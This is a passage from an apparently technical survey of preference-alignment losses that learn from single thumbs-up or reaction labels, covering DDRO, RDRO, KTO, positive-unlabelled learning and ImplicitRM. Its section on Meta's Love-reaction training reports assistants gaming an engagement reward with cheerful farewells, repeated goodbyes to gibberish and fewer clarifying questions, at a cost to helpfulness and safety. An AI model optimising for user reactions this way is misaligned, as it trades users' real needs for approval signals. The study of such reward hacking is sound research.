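BCO and KTO also contrast the two samples. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, describe both as estimating how far apart the two distributions are, and in their account the best policy multiplies the reference model by an increasing function of $p^+/p^-$. In DDRO, by contrast, the trained model takes the place of $p^+$ itself. That requires an expression for $p^-$, which comes from the mixture assumption:

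$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \alpha\,p^+(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,p^-(y \mid x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the assumed approval rate, the same at every prompt. Solving for $p^-$, dividing by $p^+$ and then putting $\pi_\theta$ in place of $p^+$ gives the model's version of the ratio $p^-/p^+$:

$$g_\theta(x,y) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} - \alpha\right).$$

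The theory allows a whole family of losses for fitting this ratio. In practice DDRO starts from the logistic one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{O=1}\big[\log(1+g_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{O=0}\big[\log(1+1/g_\theta)\big],$$

which is the ordinary loss of a classifier that gives an answer a probability of $1/(1+g_\theta)$ of being an approved one. Multiplying $g_\theta$ by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ turns it into PIPA-M's odds of disapproval with $g(x)$ fixed at $\alpha$. DDRO is therefore PIPA-M with a constant rate and equal total weight on the two kinds of label.

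### What the proof establishes

A method is statistically consistent if its estimate converges to the quantity it is meant to estimate as the amount of data grows. For DDRO, that quantity is $p^+$. Higuchi and Suzuki bound the expected squared difference between $\pi_\theta$ and $p^+$, averaged over approved answers. If the family of models includes $p^+$, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{M}$, where $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of approved and disapproved answers.

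This holds for a model that minimises the loss over the whole family, and gradient training may not find one. The answers in each group must be independent draws, the reference model must be exactly the assumed mixture, and the two groups must have the same distribution of prompts. As technical conditions, $p^-/p^+$ must also have a finite maximum, and every answer that raters ever approve must have at least some minimum probability under $p^+$.

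As with BCO, approved and disapproved answers from one log have the same prompt distribution only when the approval rate is the same at every prompt, so assuming a shared prompt distribution there is equivalent to assuming a constant $\alpha$. A developer can force the prompts to match by keeping one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down answer for each, but the reference model's own approval rate will still vary across prompts, so a constant $\alpha$ will still be wrong.

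The bound is also very loose for long answers. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. DDRO's bound contains one over the square of the smallest such probability, or $10^{60}$, which no dataset could offset. The squared difference is also a weak measure here. If neither distribution gives any answer a probability above one in a million, the squared difference is below $10^{-12}$ before training begins. The proof is more useful for identifying the loss's target than for predicting how close a real model will get to it.

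### Preferences that go in a circle

Higuchi and Suzuki object to the Bradley–Terry model because it can't represent some preferences, however much data one collects. Suppose raters prefer answer D to E 70% of the time, E to F 70% of the time, and F to D 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of each preference equal a difference in rewards, so

$$r_D - r_E = r_E - r_F = r_F - r_D = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.85.$$

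The three differences must add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. But three differences of about 0.85 add up to 2.54. The model can satisfy all three equations only if every preference is 50%.

This can happen even when every rater is rational. If one rater ranks the answers D > E > F, another E > F > D, and a third F > D > E, then two of the three prefer D to E, two prefer E to F, and two prefer F to D.

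DDRO has a well-defined target even here, because $p^+$ is only the distribution of winning answers. Suppose the reference model gives D, E and F probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and raters compare random pairs of its answers, choosing at random when the two are identical. D then makes up 52% of the winners, E 26% and F 22%. F gains mainly because it tends to beat D, its most frequent opponent, so the target depends on how often each pair is compared. If the three answers were equally common, each would win half its comparisons and the target would be the reference model. Bradley–Terry would give them equal rewards and so lead to the same policy. The target doesn't resolve the disagreement between raters, and Takahashi and colleagues define "true human preference" as the distribution that an annotator's labels produce, not something all people share.

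The objection about preference cycles does not apply to real approval labels, because each label concerns one answer and any set of approval probabilities puts the answers in order. Cycles are therefore no reason to choose DDRO over BCO or PIPA for thumbs data. For paired data, *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to work with ratios. It generalises DPO's loss so that the model matches ratios of the target policy's probabilities, which identify the policy without a reward model or $Z(x)$.

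### Why DDRO's training is unstable

The ratio $p^-/p^+$ has no upper limit. It is 14.7 for C in the running example, but it would be about 1,500 if raters approved C one time in a thousand, and infinite if they never approved it. Yamada and colleagues show that the largest value of a ratio governs how quickly an estimate built on it converges. The ratio can be unbounded even for two normal distributions with the same spread whose averages differ by half a unit. Takahashi and colleagues give the lack of an upper limit as one reason for DDRO's instability, since people may approve some answers they never reject, and reject others they never approve.

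With the logistic loss, the problem appears at the other end, where $g_\theta$ approaches zero. This happens when the model raises an answer's probability to $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\alpha$. At that point the loss for a thumbs-down on the answer is infinite, and beyond it the logarithm is undefined. For A the limit is 0.5/0.62, or 0.806. At the correct policy, where A has a probability of 0.726, one thumbs-down on A pushes its log-ratio down with a strength of 8.5, against 1.5 for a thumbs-up. If A overshoots to 0.80, the strength of the thumbs-down is 123. The best answers belong near the limit, so training moves the model toward the region where a single stray thumbs-down can dominate an update.

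Higuchi and Suzuki deal with the spikes by passing each term of the loss through $\log\sigma$, which flattens large losses. The proof does not cover the flattened loss, which is minimized by a different policy. If an answer is more than twice as common among approved answers as among disapproved ones, its probability now rises to its upper limit, provided the other answers leave room. An answer that is more than twice as common among disapproved answers is pushed towards zero. In the running example, the best policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.81, 0.19 and 0, whereas the conditioned policy gives them 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03.

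DDRO's published objective also has a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. But Takahashi and colleagues, citing an appendix to the DDRO paper, say the gradient omits this penalty to keep training stable, so the penalty cannot keep the model close to the reference. In their own runs, models trained with DDRO and the flattened loss moved too far from the reference.

### A ceiling on every answer

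The limit that causes trouble for DDRO is a real property of the conditioned policy. Since no approval probability exceeds one,

$$p(y \mid x, O=1) \;\le\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{P(O=1 \mid x)}.$$

The ceilings for A, B and C are 0.81, 0.48 and 0.32. Under the conditioned policy, each answer's probability is its ceiling times its approval probability, which is 90% for A, 50% for B and 10% for C. Conditioning can make an answer at most 11% more likely on a prompt where raters approve 90% of what the reference model writes, but up to a hundred times more likely where they approve 1%.

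RDRO fits the ratio $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which never exceeds $1/\alpha$ under the mixture assumption. Yamada and colleagues had introduced this "relative" density ratio for tasks such as detecting outliers. Its denominator is a mixture that includes the numerator's distribution, so it can't vanish where the numerator is large. In their illustrations, with 300 points from each distribution, the estimates tended to improve as $\alpha$ rose. They were free to choose $\alpha$ for stability, whereas in RDRO it is also supposed to be the approval rate.

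The loss begins with a classifier that separates approved answers from the reference model's answers, with the log-ratio $h_\theta$ as its log-odds:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1+e^{h_\theta})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{O=1}\big[\log(1+e^{-h_\theta})\big].$$

The mixture assumption replaces the first average with $\alpha$ times the average over approved answers plus $1-\alpha$ times the average over disapproved ones. Since $\log(1+e^{-h}) = \log(1+e^{h}) - h$, the result is

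$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDRO}} = \mathbb{E}_{O=1}\big[(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{h_\theta}) - h_\theta\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{O=0}\big[\log(1+e^{h_\theta})\big].$$

A thumbs-up pushes the log-ratio up with strength $1-(1+\alpha)\sigma(h_\theta)$. This strength reaches zero when $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}} = 1/\alpha$ and turns negative above that ceiling, so an answer that overshoots comes back down even if every rater approves it. A thumbs-down pushes it down with strength $(1-\alpha)\sigma(h_\theta)$, which fades as the answer becomes rare. Neither strength exceeds one, so RDRO limits each example before the examples are added together. Gradient clipping, the usual remedy for spikes, only shortens the update after one extreme example has set its direction.

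This ceiling also makes $\alpha$ a regulariser. An approved answer can become at most ten times as likely at $\alpha = 0.1$, twice as likely at 0.5, and 11% more likely at 0.9. Takahashi and colleagues therefore drop the KL penalty. The limit is severe for long texts because it applies to the whole answer. At $\alpha = 0.39$ the log-ratio cannot exceed 0.94, so the average token's probability in a 300-token answer can rise by only about 0.3%. At that log-ratio, KTO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference point of zero would still push the answer's probability up at almost full strength.

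RDRO needs no flattening, so its proof covers the loss used in training. Its error bound doesn't depend on a minimum answer probability, and $1/\alpha$ replaces the largest value of $p^-/p^+$, which makes the constants much smaller than DDRO's. The other assumptions remain, including the shared prompts and the constant rate. The proof also requires that the loss not change too abruptly with the ratio. The logistic loss satisfies this only if the model keeps every answer's ratio away from zero, but training pushes the ratios of the worst answers toward zero.

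### If the assumed rate is wrong

For one prompt with plenty of labels, RDRO's loss is lowest when

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{\alpha\,p^+(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,p^-(y \mid x)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is correct, the denominator equals the reference model and the formula gives the conditioned policy. Otherwise, the targets may not add up to one.

| Assumed $\alpha$ | Target for A | Target for B | Target for C | Sum | Best policy if no other answer exists |
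|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 |
| 0.62 (correct) | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.65, 0.29, 0.06 |

If $\alpha$ is too low, the targets add up to 1.24, so no model can meet them, and the best available policy is somewhat sharper than it should be. If $\alpha$ is too high, the policy stays closer to the reference model, and the missing 8% of probability could go to unlabelled answers.

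None of these errors changes whether an answer's probability rises or falls. Its target equals its reference probability exactly when $p^+ = p^-$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. At the start of training, when $h_\theta = 0$, both kinds of label push with strength $(1-\alpha)/2$, so $\alpha$ doesn't affect the balance between them either. A wrong $\alpha$ therefore affects how far the model moves, much as a different penalty on drift would. This is a fairly good reason to think a moderate error does little harm at a single prompt.

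### The 2026 comparison

Takahashi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 3 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion) on two datasets. UF-G is a subset of UltraFeedback filtered for helpfulness, with 6,088 approved and 9,644 disapproved answers. MIX-14K has 6,750 of each, made by splitting pairs into individually labelled answers. They set $\alpha$ to the share of approved answers in each dataset, 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K, and ran each experiment three times. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, in per cent, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

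| Model | UF-G: KTO | UF-G: DDRO | UF-G: RDRO | MIX-14K: KTO | MIX-14K: DDRO | MIX-14K: RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3B | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 |

On UF-G, RDRO had the highest average for every model, and its lead over DDRO and KTO was statistically significant for the two Llama models. On MIX-14K, RDRO and DDRO performed about equally, and KTO was clearly worse only with the largest model. The latest version of the paper adds DPO and SimPO as baselines, but both train on pairs of responses, so they are less relevant to choosing a method for single labels.

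Takahashi and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the prompts. Every prompt in MIX-14K has one approved and one disapproved answer, which makes the task easier, while each prompt in UF-G has only one or the other. UF-G is thus closer to a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the assumption of a constant approval rate is less secure there. In MIX-14K the approval rate is one half at every prompt by construction, yet RDRO shows no advantage over DDRO. So the guarantee probably didn't produce the gain.

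The ceiling is a likelier explanation, since it kept RDRO from moving as far as DDRO. KTO's weights may matter too, since equal weights put its break-even probability at 50% on a dataset where only 39% of labels are thumbs-up. After training on UF-G, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 19% on BIG-Bench Hard with KTO, 62% with DDRO and 70% with RDRO. After training on MIX-14K, it scored between 67% and 70% with all three methods. The gap on UF-G therefore looks more like KTO damaging the model than RDRO teaching it to reason.

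The mixture assumption also fails in these experiments because the reference models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, did not write the rated answers. The dataset card for *UltraFeedback* lists answers from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 33B. The share of 0.39 is therefore how often raters approved other models' answers, and the reference model's own approval rate could be quite different.

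### Rates that vary by prompt

Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that $\alpha$ stands in for a rate that depends on the prompt. They also measured win rates over a range of values of $\alpha$ on both datasets. Such a sweep can show whether the exact value matters, but not whether one value is good enough for every prompt, because each run uses the same $\alpha$ for easy and hard questions.

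The two prompts from the discussion of BCO show the difference. Raters approve 62% of the reference model's answers to the first and 28% to the second. With 1,000 labels from each, 45% of all labels are thumbs-up. If $\alpha$ is set to that share, RDRO's target for each answer is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(O=1 \mid x,y)}{\alpha},$$

which is the conditioned policy with the overall approval rate in place of the prompt's own. The targets at a prompt add up to its approval rate divided by $\alpha$. That is 1.37 at the easier prompt, which no model can satisfy, and 0.63 at the harder one, where answers that nobody judged could absorb the other 37%. The best answer to the harder question should rise from 0.50 to 0.89. Its target is only 0.55.

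Like balanced KTO, RDRO also has trouble with hard questions, because it pushes down any answer whose approval probability is below the approved share of the whole dataset, even the best answer to its prompt. No choice of $\alpha$ changes this threshold, because the two groups of labels carry equal weight. The threshold may be higher in practice. The published code for RDRO puts the losses for both kinds of label in one list. If the training program takes a plain average over that list, disapproved answers count for more on UF-G than they do in the formula, and an answer would need 50% approval to be pushed up, instead of 39%.

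## Meta's Love reactions: rare approval and missing labels

Most of the methods so far learn from both approved and disapproved answers, but most people who use a chatbot press no button. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's assistant on the Love reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. A heart is a fairly clear observation of $O = 1$, but it has no counterpart for $O = 0$, so they labelled every answer without a heart as $O = 0$.

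Meta's researchers preferred the heart to the thumbs-up because it correlated more strongly with whether people came back. For each 10-percentage-point increase in a new user's first-day rate of hearts, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that hearts cause users to return.

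The reward model, called P[Love], is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a classifier on top. It estimates the probability of a heart from the latest prompt, the answer and up to ten turns of conversation. On 5,000 later conversations, an answer with a heart outscored one without 85% of the time. Most such pairs come from different conversations, so much of this result could come from recognising conversations in which people give hearts.

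### Undoing the resampling

With one heart per thousand messages, a random sample would contain very few positive examples. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million conversations in which 100,000 answers had hearts. The odds of a heart were 1 to 9 in this set, against 1 to 999 in live use. The difference is a factor of 111, which adds 4.71 to the intercept through its sampling term. If $q$ is the model's score and $p$ the live probability of a heart, then

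$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{111}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = \frac{q}{q + 111\,(1-q)}.$$

| Score after resampling | Live probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02% |
| 0.10 | 0.10% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a roughly 0.9% chance of a Love reaction in deployment, which is nine times the average but far below 50%. KTO trained on this set with equal weights would also break even at 0.9%, so it would make nearly all of the assistant's responses less likely.

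The correction doesn't change how answers to the same prompt rank by Love score. Han and colleagues' training procedure draws four answers to a prompt and learns from the one it selects, and the answer with the highest Love score is the same before and after correction. A method that uses the log-odds as its reward can also skip the correction, which shifts every answer's log-odds by the same 4.71, because a constant shift cancels in the penalised objective.

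The size of a difference between scores does change, which matters when scores are averaged across prompts. Suppose one new model raises the live probability of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2% at one prompt, and another raises it from 5% to 10% at a different prompt. The second model gains fifty times as many extra hearts, but its uncorrected score rises by only 0.071, compared with 0.082 for the first, so the first model wrongly gets the higher average.

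Adding the score to another reward causes a similar problem. The uncorrected score changes 90 times as fast as the live probability when that probability is around 0.1%, but only 0.8 times as fast when it is around 10%, so no single weight on the Love reward can compensate for both.

Conditioning on a heart also requires the corrected probability. If two answers have live heart probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, the conditioned policy should raise the first relative to the second by a factor of 10. Their uncorrected scores are 0.53 and 0.10, which would raise it by a factor of only 5.3.

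Han and colleagues describe no such correction. They evaluated the classifier with a measure that does not depend on label proportions. Their main evidence that the classifier predicts live behaviour is a correlation, which is unaffected by a constant offset or a change of scale.

### Predicting and raising the live rate

For that test, they scored the answers of ten earlier versions of the assistant to the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta had tried that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but a correlation in that range is still strong enough to justify using the score to screen new releases. However, none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation does not show that the score stays accurate once a model is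 trained to raise it.

To find out, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the Love reward, and assigned users to them at random.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
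| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With a million prompts per version, the baseline receives about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 (up 9.7%) and the aggressive version 1,280 (up 28%). The published confidence intervals correspond to increases of 1–19% for the moderate version and 19–37% for the aggressive one. They treat every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider. The aggressive version's interval would very likely still exclude zero, but the moderate version's might not.

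The average Love score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions. At scores this low, a relative change in the score roughly equals the relative change in probability, so the reward model predicted somewhat larger gains than were observed among users. The gap is within the margin of error for both versions.

Both trained models wrote more cheerfully and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. They also started ending conversations with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row to a user typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

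These endings account for little of the measured gain. Goodbyes rose from 0.72% to 2.8% of answers. Even if each additional goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, that rise would increase the overall rate of hearts by only about 2%, compared with the 28% observed. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

If an answer is twice as likely to receive a heart, conditioning on a heart should make it twice as common. In the aggressive version, goodbyes became almost four times as common, about what conditioning on two independent hearts would produce. Even the predicted doubling may overstate the effect of the goodbye itself, because people who are leaving tend to say so, receive a goodbye and then react to the whole conversation. Among answers to the same prompt, a goodbye might receive no more hearts than the others.

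Meta had the same difficulty with thumbs-up in its character chatbots. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Users also tended to reward a concrete answer rather than the clarifying question before it, which trained the reward model to prefer long answers over useful questions. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict labels by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer.

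That last finding, from a live product, is direct evidence that the intercept varies across prompts. Nie and colleagues concluded that such models were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, and they kept the thumbs-up model only as an additional score for selecting training examples.

### Single labels against pairs

Han and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on unrelated conversations might not be able to rank two answers to the same prompt. They tested this on Anthropic's public dataset of paired helpfulness comparisons. They kept one answer at random from each pair, labelled it 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not, and trained a classifier on these single labels. It picked the preferred answer in new pairs with about 3% lower accuracy than a Bradley–Terry model trained on complete pairs. The gap shrank as the data grew and became marginal beyond 100,000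 samples.

This result is encouraging, especially since the classifier was given only half of the answers. But as with KTO's split pairs, every prompt had an even chance of a positive label. Every answer also had a label from someone who had read it, so the experiment did not test the effect of missing labels.

### When silence can stand for disapproval

Let $R = 1$ if a user reacts to an answer, and suppose that people react only to answers they approve of. Write $c(x,y)$ for the chance that someone who approves of an answer also reacts to it. Then

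$$P(R=1 \mid x,y) = c(x,y)\,P(O=1 \mid x,y).$$

If $c$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels when we condition on a reaction:

$$p(y \mid x, R=1) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,c\,P(O=1 \mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,c\,P(O=1 \mid x,y')} = p(y \mid x, O=1).$$

Conditioning on a heart then gives the same policy as conditioning on approval, however rare hearts are. The chance of reacting can differ between prompts, as long as it does not depend on the answer.

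In the running example, suppose that 0.16% of approving users react, whichever answer they see. A million answers from the reference model then receive 720 hearts for A, 240 for B and 32 for C. These are 73%, 24% and 3% of the total, exactly the probabilities that the conditioned policy assigns to the three answers.

Now suppose B is a warm farewell, and people who approve of it react four times as often as people who approve of A or C, at 0.4% instead of 0.1%. The counts become 450 for A, 600 for B and 20 for C. Conditioning on a heart now gives B a probability of 56% and A only 42%, although raters approve of A far more often. The overall rate of hearts is still about 0.1%, so we can't detect the change from that rate.

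Refusals are probably a real example of this. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

Even a uniform chance of reacting changes what some methods learn. When hearts are rare, their odds are almost equal to their probability, which is proportional to the probability of approval. A method that aims at the odds-tilted policy, such as PIPA-N, would therefore end up near the conditioned policy for approval if it treated silence as disapproval. In the running example, the ranking would stay the same, but A, the best answer, would get 73% instead of 93%.

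### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

This is a case of positive-unlabelled learning, in which some positive examples have labels and everything else is unknown. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the field. Its examples include medical records, where a missing diagnosis does not mean that the patient is healthy. The usual assumption is that labelled examples are "selected completely at random" from the positive ones, which here means that $c$ is the same for all prompts and answers. Under this assumption, a classifier that treats unlabelled examples as negative still ranks all examples correctly, and dividing its output by $c$ gives the probability that an example is positive.

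Bekker and Davis also describe a weaker assumption, that clearer positives are more likely to get a label. This assumption preserves the ranking of answers but not the ratios between them. For example, if the chance of reacting were proportional to the approval probability, the probability of a heart would be proportional to the square of the approval probability, and conditioning on one heart would act like conditioning on two thumbs-up. If the chance of reacting depends on the answer in an unknown way, neither the ranking nor the ratios hold, and learning requires further assumptions.

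Instead of calling silent answers negative, one can subtract the hidden positives from them. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, start from a standard form of this idea. Let $\alpha$ be the approval rate, $\ell_+$ the loss on an answer if it is approved and $\ell_-$ the loss if it is disapproved. With full labels, a classifier would minimise

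$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{O=1}[\ell_+] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{O=0}[\ell_-].$$

All answers together are a mixture of approved and disapproved ones, so $(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{O=0}[\ell_-] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_-] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{O=1}[\ell_-]$. Substituting this gives an objective with no disapproved answers in it:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{O=1}[\ell_+] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{O=1}[\ell_-] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_-].$$

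This reverses PMPO's subtraction by removing approved answers from the set of all answers to find the disapproved ones. The reference model can supply a sample of that set.

The formula requires $\alpha$, which Kiryo and colleagues assume is known. With the logistic loss at one prompt, the classifier's best estimate of an answer's approval probability is $\alpha$ times the answer's share of approved answers, divided by its share of all answers. A makes up 72.6% of approved answers and 50% of all answers, so its estimate is $1.45\alpha$. The estimates for B and C are $0.81\alpha$ and $0.16\alpha$.

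| Assumed approval rate | Estimated approval of A, B, C | Resulting odds-tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (silence is disapproval) | 0.15%, 0.08%, 0.02% | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 |
| 30% | 44%, 24%, 5% | 0.78, 0.19, 0.02 |
| 62% (correct) | 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.93, 0.06, 0.005 |
| 80% | A would exceed 100% | None: objective unbounded |

The reactions are consistent with any assumed rate up to 69%, where A's estimate reaches 100%. They therefore determine the conditioned policy but not the odds-tilted one. Of these two policies, paired comparisons determine only the odds-tilted one.

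A flexible classifier can also drive the subtracted part of the objective below zero on its training data, although a real loss on disapproved answers cannot be negative. Kiryo and colleagues showed this on handwritten digits, 100 of them labelled as even and 59,900 unlabelled. The training loss went negative while the classifier got worse on new digits. Replacing negative values of the subtracted part with zero largely prevented this and gave the lowest error on new digits. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the same objective to cases where one class is much rarer than the other.

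The most direct way to learn $\alpha$ is to ask people about a sample of the silent answers. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in radiology. Radiologists often leave a minor finding out of a report, so its absence does not mean that the patient is free of it. Compared with radiologists' separate readings of the same images, the reports omitted 11% of cases of fluid around the lungs and 44% of cases of an enlarged heart. The paper builds the positive-unlabelled correction into DPO with a separate rate for each subtype of finding, so the chance of a mention must be constant only within a subtype. A chatbot developer could similarly estimate one rate for farewells and another for coding answers.

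Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, guess the missing labels instead. They fit a reward to a small set of paired comparisons, find the threshold that best separates winners from losers, and treat unrated answers above it as good. A Mistral model trained this way on 1% of UltraFeedback consistently outperformed strong baselines trained on 10%. But the method fixes in advance what share of the unrated answers is good, and it uses one threshold for all prompts. That threshold is also different from the point at which a rater would approve of an answer, since a winner may only have been paired with a worse answer.

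### ImplicitRM: separating approval from the urge to react

Two methods from 2026 try to handle missing labels without knowing the approval rate beforehand. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicitRM, which learns from actions such as copying an answer. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy friendly conversation, even when they enjoy it. ImplicitRM therefore trains one network to estimate approval, $\hat p$, and another to estimate the chance of acting, $\hat c$, which can vary with the prompt and the answer.

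Each answer belongs to one of four groups, according to whether the user approved and whether the user was inclined to act. An answer that someone copied must be in the group with both. For an answer that nobody copied, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user approved anyway:

$$P(O=1 \mid R=0, x,y) = \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat c)}{1-\hat p\,\hat c}.$$

If $\hat p = 0.9$ and $\hat c = 0.5$, this probability is 82%, so the silent answer counts as 82% approved and 18% disapproved in the approval network's training. At the rates of Meta's Love reactions, silence would lower the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Training alternates between computing these probabilities and updating the two networks, as in expectation–maximisation.

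Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss with full labels, provided that the group probabilities are correct. Getting those probabilities right is most of the difficulty, because the data show only how often people react, which depends on the product $\hat p\,\hat c$. A reaction rate of 0.09% could come from 90% approval and a 0.1% chance of acting, or from 0.1% approval and a 90% chance of acting. The two networks have the same design and the same input, so swapping their outputs would leave the likelihood unchanged. The objective therefore cannot separate approval from the chance of acting, and any separation must come from the starting values, the limits of the networks or early stopping.

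For the experiments, the researchers split the scores in three rated datasets at the median into approved and disapproved. They then hid some approvals to imitate missing feedback. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as disapproval | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
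| Non-negative positive-unlabelled learning | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM with $\hat c$ frozen | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on every dataset, but the simulation did not include the problem that motivated the method. The chance of acting depended only on whether the answer was truly approved, and reactions were hidden at random, so every approved answer was equally likely to show one. Ordinary positive-unlabelled learning already covers this case, called selection completely at random. Wang, Yang and colleagues take the drop with $\hat c$ frozen as evidence that the chance of acting varied between answers. A simpler explanation in this simulation is that the frozen network had the wrong average value.

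Using $R^2$ also penalises the simplest method for an error that is easy to fix. Suppose half of the answers are approved and only 10% of the approvals are visible. A classifier that ranks the answers perfectly but treats a missing reaction as disapproval predicts 0.1 for approved answers and 0 for the others. Its $R^2$ is about −0.6, and dividing its predictions by 0.1 would raise $R^2$ to 1.

The reinforcement-learning results are harder to explain by scale alone, because GRPO, the algorithm used, compares answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against each reward model, and another language model judged how safely the resulting models handled harmful requests. On the HarmBench test, the safety score was 0.84 with the reward model trained to count missing reactions as disapproval, 0.91 with the best competing method and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.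 On WildGuardMix, the scores were 0.77, 0.84 and 0.88. ImplicitRM thus seems to rank answers better too, at least when reactions are missing at random.

### C-BPO: other people's writing as unlabelled data

C-BPO, the method in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, applies the positive-unlabelled formula directly to a language model. It treats the user's own writing as thumbs-up and other people's writing as unlabelled. Penalising everything other people wrote would teach the model to avoid ordinary good headlines or abstracts as well as other people's quirks.

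The method keeps BCO's losses for approved and disapproved answers as $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell_+] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell_-] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell_-]\big\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much other people's writing overlaps with what the user would write. This use doesn't strictly fit the theory, because positive-unlabelled learning requires the unlabelled set to contain examples from the same distribution as the positive ones, and other people's texts are not samples of this user's writing. The paper argues that the mixture assumption holds for shared features instead of whole texts, so $\alpha$ is better understood as a tuned correction than as an approval rate.

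The tests used five writing tasks and compared each model's output with what the user had written. The table gives ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Forum posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
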